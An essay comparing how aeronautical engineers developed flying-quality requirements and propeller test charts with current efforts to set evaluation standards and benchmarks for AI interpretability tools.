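In 1921 the engineer Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen reported on two years of flight tests at NACA's new laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia. These were the most extensive tests of stability and control yet. Norton and Allen concluded that a pilot generally couldn't tell a stable machine from an unstable one, and was just as satisfied with the unstable one if the forces on the controls were small. This seemed to count against requiring stability at all. In hindsight, it also suggested that pilots were poor judges of stability but noticed how hard they had to push and pull the controls.

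Opinion moved towards stability over the next fifteen years, mainly because the pilot's job changed. Flights grew longer, so constant correction became exhausting. Landing speeds rose, pilots began to fly through cloud on instruments, and they had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio. By 1935 almost everyone agreed that an aeroplane needed some stability and that a fighter needed a different amount from a transport, but they still had no figure for either.

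### The first written requirements

According to *Journey in Aeronautical Research* (Phillips, 1998), a memoir by a career Langley engineer, Edward Warner made the first American attempt to write requirements for flying qualities. Warner was a consultant to Douglas on the DC-4, a large airliner. He asked airline pilots, engineers and researchers what they wanted from an aeroplane and how to test for it. He also sat on NACA's main committee, and asked it to try the requirements in flight.

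The Langley staff turned Warner's survey into a tentative schedule of flying qualities and tests, giving priority to qualities they could define by instrument measurements. In the autumn of 1937 they tried the schedule on a five-seat Stinson cabin aeroplane (Soule, 1940, *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*).

Some of the instruments the team needed didn't exist. To measure the force on the rudder pedal, they borrowed a gauge that Bendix had developed for car brakes. For the other controls, they built a device with four small hydraulic cylinders that attached to the control wheel. They also wanted to know whether people without NACA's recording equipment could run the tests, so they filmed ordinary cockpit instruments with a small cine camera. The stopwatch was unreadable on the film because its hands were too thin and its face was white.

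One requirement concerned a slow oscillation in which a disturbed aeroplane repeatedly gains and loses speed. Each cycle had to last at least 40 seconds, and the swings had to shrink to a fifth of their original size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were too short at every speed up to 140 miles an hour. But Soule had little faith in the limit, and warned that most of the schedule's numbers were "quantitatively unreliable" because nobody had enough data on what counted as satisfactory.

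### Sixteen aeroplanes

Robert Gilruth then led a much larger programme at Langley, with Melvin Gough as chief test pilot. According to Phillips, the team fitted an aeroplane with instruments that recorded its speed, rotation and acceleration, the position of the controls, and the forces on them. A test pilot flew a fixed series of manoeuvres, and the engineers compared the records with the pilot's opinion. Phillips considers this procedure a notable original contribution, though it would later seem routine.

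By 1941 the team had fully tested 16 aeroplanes, ranging from light aircraft to a bomber with a 150-foot wingspan. *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Gilruth, 1943) gives the resulting requirements and the reasons for each one.

The 40-second rule was dropped after tests found no correlation between the slow oscillation and how well pilots could fly an aeroplane. The oscillation developed so gradually that pilots corrected it easily. Gilruth required a different, much faster oscillation to disappear after one cycle. Gusts set off this faster oscillation, and rough air felt worse in an aeroplane that didn't damp it quickly.

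It mattered that Gilruth tested many different aeroplanes. The same laboratory also took part in a project to fit a single Brewster bomber with a series of different tails, to give designers systematic data. Phillips, who worked on the project, thought it an excellent example of what not to study in flight. The parts took a long time to build, there were too many combinations to test, and the results wouldn't necessarily have applied to other designs. Designers learned much more from Gilruth's tests of whatever aeroplanes were available.

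### Stick force per g

Gilruth's best-known requirement concerns how hard a pilot has to pull on the stick in a turn. In level flight the wings support the aeroplane's weight, which pilots call 1 g. In a tight turn they support several times that weight, and this multiple is called the load factor. Each aeroplane has an allowable load factor, above which the pilot risks damaging the structure.

To measure stick force per g, the pilot flies progressively tighter steady turns while instruments record the pull on the stick and the acceleration. Suppose a fighter pilot has adjusted the controls so that level flight needs no pull, and then pulls with 10 pounds of force to hold a 3 g turn. The turn adds 2 g to the 1 g of level flight, so the stick force per g is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 pounds per g.

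Gilruth set three limits. The figure had to be below 6 pounds per g for fighters and other light types, and below 50 for transports and heavy bombers. In any aeroplane, reaching the allowable load factor had to take a pull of at least 30 pounds. For a fighter with an allowable load factor of 9, which is 8 g more than level flight, the minimum is therefore 30 ÷ 8, or about 4 pounds per g. The fighter in the example passes because its 5 pounds per g is between 4 and 6. A transport with an allowable load factor of 3 would need at least 30 ÷ 2 = 15 pounds per g.

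The limits are based on different kinds of evidence. Fighter pilots described anything above 6 pounds per g as heavy, while in bombers and transports, which don't manoeuvre continuously, 50 pounds per g was not excessive. The 30-pound minimum protects the structure, since a pilot who could reach the limit with a light pull might overload the wings by accident. Gilruth set the limit for the pull needed in landing at 80 per cent of the force a pilot can exert with one hand.

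Pilots said only that an aeroplane felt heavy, and engineers had to work out which measurable quantity lay behind the complaint. Stick force per g worked better than the change in stick force with speed in straight flight, because it relates what the pilot does to how the aeroplane responds. The change with speed is also easy to measure, but later tests on fighters showed that it mattered less, mainly affecting how tired pilots became on long flights. A single figure can describe the relationship between force and acceleration only if the two rise in proportion, so Gilruth made that a separate requirement.

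Gilruth acknowledged that all control systems have some friction, and that nobody could yet say how far it might keep a released control from returning to its original position. He also expected the requirements to be revised further as knowledge improved. Wartime tests of the British Hurricane and Spitfire then confirmed most of them. The practice of giving reasons also continued. When the US military later issued a flying-qualities specification, the AF Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Background Information and User Guide* set out some of the data and arguments behind it.

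The engineers had chosen what to measure, built instruments, collected measurements and opinions on many aircraft, set thresholds, and revised them. These steps overlapped. Soule describes engineers choosing quantities, developing instruments and collecting data at the same time. The data led Gilruth to change the choice of quantities.

### What would count as a satisfactory tool?

A satisfactory aeroplane was one that a pilot could fly safely, accurately and without becoming exhausted. The obvious equivalent is an interpretability tool that helps its user make a correct decision. The user might be a developer trying to remove a fault, or an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release.

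Requirements about what a user can do may also last longer than requirements about how a device works. By the 1930s engineers took it for granted that an aeroplane should be inherently stable. Decades later, designers made fighters unstable so that they would respond faster, and added automatic controls that correct the motion so the aeroplane still feels stable to its pilot. Similarly, a requirement that auditors find a certain share of hidden faults would apply equally to a sparse autoencoder, the Jacobian lens or whatever replaces them, whereas a requirement for accurate reconstruction applies only to tools that reconstruct something.

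The comparison is weaker for opinions. Pilots could feel whether the controls were heavy, but users can find an explanation convincing even when it is false. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they match the model's mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. Researchers therefore have to check whether users get more things right with the tool, rather than rely on users' satisfaction as Gilruth relied on pilots' opinions.

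### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims. They argue that researchers currently judge each method by its own measures, which makes it hard to compare methods even when they are used for the same job. Researchers also tend to report favourable examples and leave out failures. The framework has five dimensions, and a strong method should do well on all of them.

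| Dimension | What it asks | An example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores that a method gives to parts of the model match the effects of changing those parts? | The correlation between the scores and the effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | The share of inputs on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
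| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it? | The three scores explained below |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | The improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

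Causal validity has the most developed mathematics. Let S be the parts that an analyst has identified, B the behaviour, and M a score for how well the model performs B, averaged over suitable inputs. To "replace" a part is to swap its activations for reference values, such as averages, that carry no information about the input. Then:

Necessity(S, B) = 1 − M(with S replaced) ÷ M(intact model)

Sufficiency(S, B) = M(with everything except S replaced) ÷ M(intact model)

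In the toy model of film reviews, one component copied information from "not" and another reversed the praise score. Suppose the intact model correctly classifies 90 out of 100 reviews such as "The film was not dull". With the two components replaced, it gets only 18 right, because it usually treats "not dull" as "dull". Necessity is therefore 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. With everything else replaced instead, it gets 63 right, so sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7.

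Specificity is the share of the total effect that falls on the target behaviour. Replacing the components reduced the model's correct answers on the negated reviews by 72. If it also reduced correct answers by 12 on plain reviews and by 6 on sarcastic ones, specificity is 72 ÷ (72 + 12 + 6) = 0.8.

A developer who wants to repair the model now has three scores but can't tell whether they are good enough. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing them with the scores for random sets of parts, each set the same size as the circuit, to see whether the circuit does better than chance. They also admit that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need to be calibrated against evidence.

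A threshold would also be of little use without a fixed way to score performance. Suppose replacing the components left the model guessing, so it got 50 of the 100 reviews right. Necessity would be only 1 − 50/90, or about 0.44, even though the model had completely lost the ability to handle "not". A rule requiring at least 0.5 would reject a circuit that the ability entirely depended on. Necessity can also be low when a model has several routes to the same answer, because another route takes over when the analyst blocks one.

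The five-dimension framework lacks theoretical grounding, but so did Gilruth's limit of 6 pounds per g, which came from comparing measurements with what pilots said. The framework's more important gap is that it treats human usefulness as one score among five, whereas Gilruth used the pilots' opinions to decide which values of the other measurements were acceptable.

Researchers could use the fifth dimension in the same way. They could give engineers explanations with a wide range of necessity and sufficiency scores and ask them to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. If the engineers predict correctly 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 75 per cent of the time with one, its usefulness is 0.15. Plotting usefulness against the other scores might reveal a threshold below which explanations stop helping. It might also reveal that one of the scores is unrelated to usefulness,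 as happened with the slow oscillation. Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor.

### Actionability

A second proposal starts with the user. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs criteria for success more than it needs new methods. They call work actionable if its insights about a model inform decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability.

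Actionability has two parts, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" to a full specification. Validation is how much evidence they have that the action works. Detailed advice about training that nobody has tried, for example, is concrete but not validated. The standard seems hard to meet even for people who support it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

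Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to say whom their work is for. A developer may need a way to change a behaviour, while a doctor may need an explanation in medical terms and a regulator may need a summary of the whole system. Gilruth likewise set separate limits for fighters and transports. A single threshold would probably be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

Success in use doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, because an intervention can work for reasons its designer has misunderstood. Orgad and colleagues therefore include faithfulness among their criteria, along with whether a finding carries over to other settings and whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. Their definition is also hard to apply in practice, because showing that people would not otherwise have made a decision requires a comparison group without the tool, which interpretability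 papers seldom include.

### Scientific standards

Lee and colleagues judge interpretability by the standards of science. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that a test could in principle prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so repeated runs should identify the same mechanism and small changes shouldn't overturn it. It must also be predictive, so researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

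The main example is a translation model. English doesn't mark the gender of "the doctor", but Spanish requires the model to choose one. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, and an analyst finds a neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might detect men. Both interpretations fit the training data, so the analyst has to test the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs, where the two interpretations predict different results.

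Lee and colleagues then rate the four families of methods in the table. Attention maps, the only family not mentioned earlier, show which other words a model uses when it processes a word.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

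No family meets all three standards. But the ratings are judgements, and someone who wanted to turn a "maybe" into a "yes" would need to know what evidence would be enough. Lee and colleagues face this problem when they suggest predicting a model's failures from the geometry of its activations. They say that such a prediction requires committing to one specific quantity, but they list several candidates without choosing one. Gilruth's team had to make that kind of choice before anyone could measure stick force per g.

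The three sets of criteria overlap on stability and on intervening to check a claim, and Fazl Barez is an author of all three papers. They differ on what to do when a result meets one standard but fails another. For example, a steering direction that reliably stops a model from insulting people is actionable even if nobody can explain it. An accurate, repeatable account of how a small model adds numbers may do well on the scientific standards without changing anyone's decision.

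### Beating the simple alternative

Orgad and colleagues cite Stephen Casper's criticism of the field's weak evaluation. In 2023, Casper argued that engineers should judge interpretability tools by the same standards as every other way of solving the same problem.

Casper illustrated this with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 a Google image classifier labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled researcher, traces the neurons and weights involved and supports a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model based on this hypothesis, the model starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people. Once the developers make the data more representative and retrain the model, the problem mostly goes away.

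Simpler methods have beaten more complex ones in some real tests. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a comparison of ways to steer language models, in which prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods. In Google DeepMind's test of tools for detecting harmful requests, a simple probe also beat a sparse autoencoder. Much as Casper does, Orgad and colleagues measure a method by what it adds to simpler ones that need no knowledge of the model's internals.

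This criterion is the easiest to turn into a requirement, because the threshold is how well the alternative performs. If prompting stops 80 per cent of bad answers, a steering method must stop more than 80 per cent, or stop as many using fewer resources. The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows that a fault exists. Bob could fix the classifier because its mistakes were obvious. For a hidden fault, the alternative is to test the model's behaviour from outside. Orgad and colleagues doubt that such testing could find every backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Comparing interpretability with outside testing would require models whose faults the researchers already knew.

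### The case for research without a purpose

Some researchers object to judging all interpretability by its usefulness. David Bau argued in 2025 for research driven by curiosity, saying that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. Orgad and colleagues largely agree. They want the field to track actionability, but don't require every project to be actionable straight away. They cite a 2021 study by Mor Geva and others, which interpreted certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches keys to stored values. The study recommended no particular action, but later researchers drew on it to develop ways of editing facts stored in a model.

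Bryan's equations are a similar case. They guided the first wind-tunnel experiments on stability, and engineers still use them, even though they were too mathematical to be much use to designers in 1911 and would have scored badly on both concreteness and validation. But more work like Bryan's would not have produced the limit of 6 pounds per g, which took people who set out to write requirements, with help from pilots and instrumented aeroplanes. This history is a reason to do curiosity-driven research, but not to expect that requirements will eventually emerge from it.

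This disagreement rests on another about what interpretability is for. Some researchers want to understand networks as completely as possible. Others think safety is the only practical goal that matters, and worry that insights which improve performance will also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader aim that covers both safety and performance. A full list of requirements for the field would have to take a side.

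People could set requirements for particular jobs without agreeing on the purpose of the whole field. Gilruth didn't have to decide whether aeroplanes were for fighting or for carrying passengers, because each type could have its own limit. Likewise, a developer who wants to remove a known fault and an auditor who wants to find an unknown one could agree on a separate number for each job. According to Lee and colleagues, the developer would need a part that stays the same from case to case, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. They add that many current interpretations fall short.

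### How far interpretability has got

Interpretability researchers have built good instruments. They can record any activation and intervene on any part of a model they have access to, which is far more than engineers could do with a brake-pedal gauge and a cine camera on the Stinson aircraft.

Interpretability researchers have only half decided what to measure. The framework by Barez and colleagues lists plausible quantities with a procedure for measuring each, which makes it roughly equivalent to the schedule that Soule's team tried in 1937. Nobody has yet found out which of those quantities matter to users.

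Researchers are accumulating measurements on many models, and shared benchmarks now score competing methods on the same tasks, but the equivalent of the pilots' opinions is much scarcer. Orgad and colleagues call studies with human users critical because earlier work suggests that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. Without such studies, researchers have nothing to set thresholds against, and the field hasn't agreed on any for necessity, sufficiency or usefulness.

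Interpretability researchers made one revision like Gilruth's when they stopped judging sparse autoencoders mainly by reconstruction accuracy. Reconstruction accuracy, like the period of an aircraft's slow oscillation, was easy to measure but turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness.

Researchers can take the next step without a theory or even good data. Soule published a figure of 40 seconds while warning that it was unreliable. Because the requirement was definite, Gilruth's team could check it against experience and drop it. Researchers could likewise set a provisional rule, for example that anyone who proposes to repair a model by editing a circuit must first show that the circuit's necessity is at least 0.7 on a stated measure of performance. The number would probably be wrong, but engineers could record which repairs worked and correct it.

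Access may be a harder problem. Gilruth's programme depended on the Army and private companies lending their aeroplanes. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, and Orgad and colleagues point out that the powerful models that raise the most safety concern are often proprietary. Outside researchers can calibrate their measures on openly available models, but they need access from the companies that own the most capable systems to test whether the same thresholds hold there.

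## What can measurement supply before there is a theory?

A requirement specifies what a design must achieve, but not which design will achieve it. To choose one, designers often have to measure how designs perform before any theory can predict it. One of Vincenti's case studies shows how engineers did this for propellers. William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, under a $4,000 contract with NACA. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that they tested 125 propellers and that aircraft engineers used the data for many years.

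### Why designers couldn't calculate a propeller

A propeller blade is a twisted wing that travels in a circle. Under the usual theory, a designer divided the blade into short strips and treated each as a small wing. The designer used the forward speed and the rotation to work out the angle at which each strip met the air. Wind-tunnel data for a wing of that shape gave the lift and drag at that angle. The designer converted these into thrust, which pulls the aeroplane forward, and torque, the resistance to turning that the engine has to overcome. Adding up the thrust and torque of all the strips gave the totals for the blade.

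A propeller speeds up the air before it reaches the blades, which changes the angle at which the air meets them. The blades may also disturb one another, and a wing section behaves differently at different speeds and on wings of different proportions. Each effect needs a correction, but Durand and Lesley wrote in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory* that no generally accepted theory could indicate how large the corrections should be.

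They tried leaving the corrections out, hoping the errors would be regular enough to remove with one simple adjustment. They had 48 wing sections tested, used the results to calculate the performance of 80 propellers, and compared the calculations with their own measurements. Within the usual working range, the calculated power was wrong by 7.6 per cent on average. It was too low in 153 cases and too high in 147, so no single factor could correct it. It was usually too low for narrow blades and too high for wide ones, but Durand and Lesley concluded that the theory in this form was fit only for rough estimates and comparisons.

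### Forty-eight propellers

Durand's first report in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* covers 48 model propellers, each three feet across, that combine five properties in every possible way.

| Property | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Pitch ratio: how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood, divided by its diameter | 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
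| Distribution of pitch along the blade | Uniform or varying |
| Average blade width, as a share of the propeller's radius | 0.15 or 0.20 |
| Outline of the blade | Nearly straight or curved and tapering |
| Driving face of the blade | Flat or hollowed |

Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. An engineer tests a device repeatedly, changing its properties or operating conditions one at a time, and tabulates the results. The grid of 48 propellers contained 24 pairs that differed only in blade width and 24 pairs that differed only in outline. A designer could therefore see what each change did and whether it had the same effect on other propellers.

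Propellers with a flat driving face were markedly more efficient, but those with a hollowed face absorbed 11 to 35 per cent more power at the same operating condition. Narrow blades were generally more efficient than wide ones, and Durand listed the exceptions by number.

Craftsmen carved the models by hand from sugar pine to fit templates, then varnished them. For each test, a large fan drew air through the tunnel at a steady speed while a motor turned the model at a series of speeds. The observers recorded thrust, torque, air speed, rotation and air density. They also checked whether the tunnel affected the results. When they narrowed the air stream from 5.5 feet to 5, thrust and torque hardly changed, but at 4 feet both rose by several per cent.

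Even so, one of the main conclusions, about pitch distribution, was wrong. In 1918 Lesley noticed that the torque reading with no propeller attached drifted slightly during a run. The team retested all the earlier models, and *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* (Durand and Lesley, 1919) reported that some of the peak efficiencies had been 1 to 3 per cent off. In the first report, uniform pitch had looked slightly more efficient than varying pitch, but in the corrected figures varying pitch was usually ahead. The other general conclusions about efficiency still held.

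### How a small model can stand for a large propeller

Engineers needed a rule for applying data from three-foot propellers to larger ones. Durand counted some fifteen conditions that might affect a propeller, including its size and shape, the stiffness of its wood, and the density and viscosity of the air. Keeping the shape the same removes many of them. He combined the rest into ratios that have no units, so their values are the same in feet or metres. If all the ratios match, the model and the full-size propeller should behave alike.

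The most important of them is V/(nD), now called the advance ratio, where V is the forward speed, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. V/n is the distance the aeroplane covers in one turn, so the advance ratio expresses that distance in propeller diameters. When two propellers of the same shape have the same advance ratio, matching parts of their blades follow paths at the same angle through the air.

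A propeller 2.5 metres across that turns 25 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 45 metres a second has an advance ratio of 45 ÷ (25 × 2.5) = 0.72. A 0.9-metre model in an air stream of 18 metres a second has the same ratio when it turns 18 ÷ (0.72 × 0.9) ≈ 27.8 times a second. The first Stanford tests used models of about this size, and one of their usual wind speeds was close to 18 metres a second.

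In air of the same density, thrust then grows with the square of the speed and the square of the diameter. The full-size propeller moves 2.5 times as fast and is about 2.78 times as wide, so its thrust should be 2.5² × 2.78², or about 48 times as great. If the model pulls with 40 newtons, the full-size one should pull with about 1,930 newtons.

The other ratios don't match in this example. The tips of the full-size blades move at about 196 metres a second and those of the model at only 79, which matters because air behaves differently as speeds approach that of sound. The model could match the tip speed by turning 69 times a second in a 45-metre-a-second stream, but the ratio that involves viscosity still wouldn't match. Durand showed that two propellers could satisfy every condition at once only if they were identical. He argued that viscosity probably mattered little in such turbulent air,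 and that compression of the air and bending of the blades could often be ignored. But he wrote that only tests on full-size propellers, not reasoning, could justify leaving these effects out.

### Using the charts

For each propeller, the team plotted thrust, torque and efficiency against the advance ratio. Efficiency is the share of the engine's power that moves the aeroplane forward. The 1919 report also lists efficiency in a table. These figures come from that table and are for two propellers that differ only in pitch.

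| Advance ratio | Efficiency of propeller 9 (pitch ratio 0.5) | Efficiency of propeller 1 (pitch ratio 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | No entry | 0.79 |
| 1.00 | No entry | 0.73 |

A designer would choose number 9 for a strong pull at low speed and number 1 for fast cruising. The missing entries show where the data for number 9 stop.

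Durand worked through an example for users. An eight-foot propeller of the same shape as number 1 turns 1,200 times a minute at 72 miles an hour, 3,000 feet up, so its advance ratio is 0.66. The designer reads the thrust and torque coefficients for that ratio from the chart, multiplies them by the air density and the appropriate powers of speed and diameter, and gets 347 pounds of thrust from about 90 horsepower, an efficiency of 74 per cent.

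Designers more often had the opposite problem. They knew the engine's power, its speed of rotation and the intended flying speed, and needed the propeller's diameter. Durand gave them a second set of charts with logarithmic scales, on which they could draw a few lines and read off the missing value. These charts were hard to use for choosing between propellers. Diehl (1924), in *The Application of Propeller Test Data to Design and Performance Calculations*, wrote that every designer who had tried to apply such data knew the difficulties. Diehl replotted the results for six of the propellers, with pitch ratios from 0.3 to 1.3, so that a designer could read off the right pitch and diameter directly.

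### The check in flight

In 1924 Lesley took five full-size propellers to Langley Field and flew them on a Vought VE-7 aeroplane, while Durand tested models of the same shapes at Stanford in front of a model of the aeroplane's nose and wings. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reports that both thrust and power were 6 to 10 per cent greater in flight than predicted from the models. Efficiency depends on the ratio of thrust to power, so the two errors largely cancelled and the predicted efficiency was close to that measured in flight.

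The flight measurements had errors of their own. The team had no instrument for measuring thrust in the air, so they worked out the aeroplane's drag from glides with almost no propeller thrust, then used it to infer the thrust in powered flight. An error of half a degree in the flight-path angle could shift the result by as much as 17 pounds. They took the engine's power from ground tests, and the engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power during the programme. Still, they thought the gap was too consistent to be accidental.

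In later flight tests, however, Crowley and Mixson (1928), in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, found that five propellers, including a duplicate of one of Lesley's, were consistently less efficient than the models. They thought the main reason was probably the higher tip speed, one of the conditions that Durand's rule left out. The blades also bent by different amounts in use, which made the propellers hard to compare. By then designers had begun to allow for such effects. Weick (1926), in *Propeller Design A Simple System Based on Model Propeller Test Data*, started from model tests of a standard Navy propeller and adjusted them for the tip speed and the aeroplane's body.

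The data were also useful to theorists. In *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, Munk (1924) used them to find a pattern that the experimenters had not relied on. He plotted the speed that each propeller gave to the air behind it against the speed of its blade tips, both divided by the flying speed. Under flight conditions the points fell on a straight line. Its slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades, and its position on their effective pitch. Two numbers could therefore summarise a propeller's behaviour, and a designer could estimate both for a new propeller of similar type.

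### Interpretability's sweeps

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing interpretability has to the 48 propellers. It covers more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two fairly small language models. The SAEs vary in design, dictionary size (from about 4,000 to 65,000 features) and the number of features active at once. *SAEBench* scores each one on eight measures. Some concern reconstruction, while others test whether the features are easy to label, whether they show absorption, and whether switching them off removes one piece of knowledge and leaves the rest.

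The best autoencoder design depended on the task. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and makes each one reconstruct the activation on its own. This gives general features a place in the smallest dictionary, where specific features are less likely to absorb them. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction, so a researcher who measured only that would have rejected them. But they were much better at keeping concepts separate, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

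The other main benchmarks vary the method more than its settings. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one fact about a thing from other facts about it. Suppose a model is processing the word "Paris", and the analyst replaces the part of the activation that the method identifies as encoding the continent with the same part from "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. One score measures how often the intended fact changes, a second measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the overall score is their average. A method could score 50 overall without isolating any fact, because swapping the entire activation could score 100 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Methods trained on examples of the desired swap did better than SAE features.

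*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two parts, and tests several models on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One part tests methods for finding circuits. It measures how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves, after subtracting the performance that remains when everything has been replaced. In the film-review example, the intact model classified 90 negated reviews correctly and the circuit alone classified 63, for a sufficiency of 0.7. If guessing gets 50 right, the corrected figure is (63 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or about 0.33. *MIB* repeats the measurement for circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the model's connections to all of them, which gives the kind of curve Durand would have plotted. It then combines the results, so the analyst doesn't have to defend one cut-off.

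The second part of *MIB* tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. The best results came from a supervised method that searches for directions whose replacement changes the answer in the predicted way. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters. For each setting, the team took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features, which should, if anything, have favoured SAEs.

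To test steering, they asked the model to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model then scored the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method gets no credit for making a model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. To test detection, they measured how well each method separated text that contained the concept from text that didn't, where a score of 0.5 again means guessing.

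| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.74 | Not applicable |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting and fine-tuning were far ahead at steering. In detection, even a classifier that only counted words beat the SAE features. The linear probe's direction was nearly the best detector in the table but the worst steering tool, so a handbook entry for "linear probe" would be useless unless it specified the task.

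Later results changed some of these figures. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pointed out that a feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily produce it in the output. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, SAE steering scores rose two to three times, which made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. How the analyst picks a feature therefore matters about as much as the choice between some of the methods in the table, and the original comparison used only one way of picking. Members of the *AxBench* team also narrowed the gap with prompting by improving how steering directions are trained.

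Unlike Durand's charts, most of these benchmarks produce a ranking. *AxBench* tried a range of steering strengths for each concept and used the one that worked best, which is a fair way to rank methods. But a practitioner who can't search for the best strength every time would learn more from the full curve of performance against strength, including the strength at which fluency collapses.

### What could a practitioner look up today?

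Suppose an engineer wants to detect requests for help with fraud in a company's own 70-billion-parameter model. Given the published results, the engineer would have reason to choose a probe or a difference of averages over a single SAE feature. If the company used one of Google's open models, the engineer could also download ready-made SAEs. The first Gemma Scope release, in 2024, had more than 400 of them, and its successor covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But the engineer couldn't look up how many labelled examples the probe needs, which layer to read in a model of that size, or how much accuracy to expect when customers write differently from the training examples, so they would have to build the probe to find out.

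Engineers could answer such questions with the propeller charts because the charts specified their operating ranges, included a rule for scaling results from small propellers to large ones, and had been checked against full-size use.

Interpretability benchmarks specify the model, layer and dataset used, but they have nothing like the advance ratio, which a designer can use to tell whether an untested situation is equivalent to a tested one. An engineer with a 70-billion-parameter model can see that *SAEBench* didn't cover it, but can't tell how much that matters.

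Sparse autoencoders have surprisingly good scaling rules. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, shows that reconstruction error falls smoothly as the dictionary grows, and gives a formula that predicts the error from the number of features and how many are active. The amount of training text needed grows as roughly the 0.6 power of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary ten times as large needs about four times as much text. Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. With these rules, a team can plan a large training run from a series of small ones. But the rules mostly predict reconstruction error, which doesn't directly measure how well the features help people understand the model.

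A result from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), comes closer to Durand's method. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature of their own. A concept usually had one only if it was common enough, and the threshold differed between dictionaries. But when they multiplied each concept's frequency in the training text by the number of live features in the dictionary, all three dictionaries followed roughly the same curve. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when this product was slightly below one.

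That product is a pure number, like the advance ratio, and it lets an analyst convert results from one size of dictionary to another. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so an analyst could expect it to contain many concepts that occur once in every million words and few that occur once in every billion. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour could use this estimate to choose a dictionary size before training one. The evidence comes from a single model and from concepts with obvious names. A theoretical analysis by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) also suggests that such rules could fail if some features form curved surfaces instead of single directions, because most of the new entries in a larger dictionary may then cover those surfaces more finely and few may represent new concepts.

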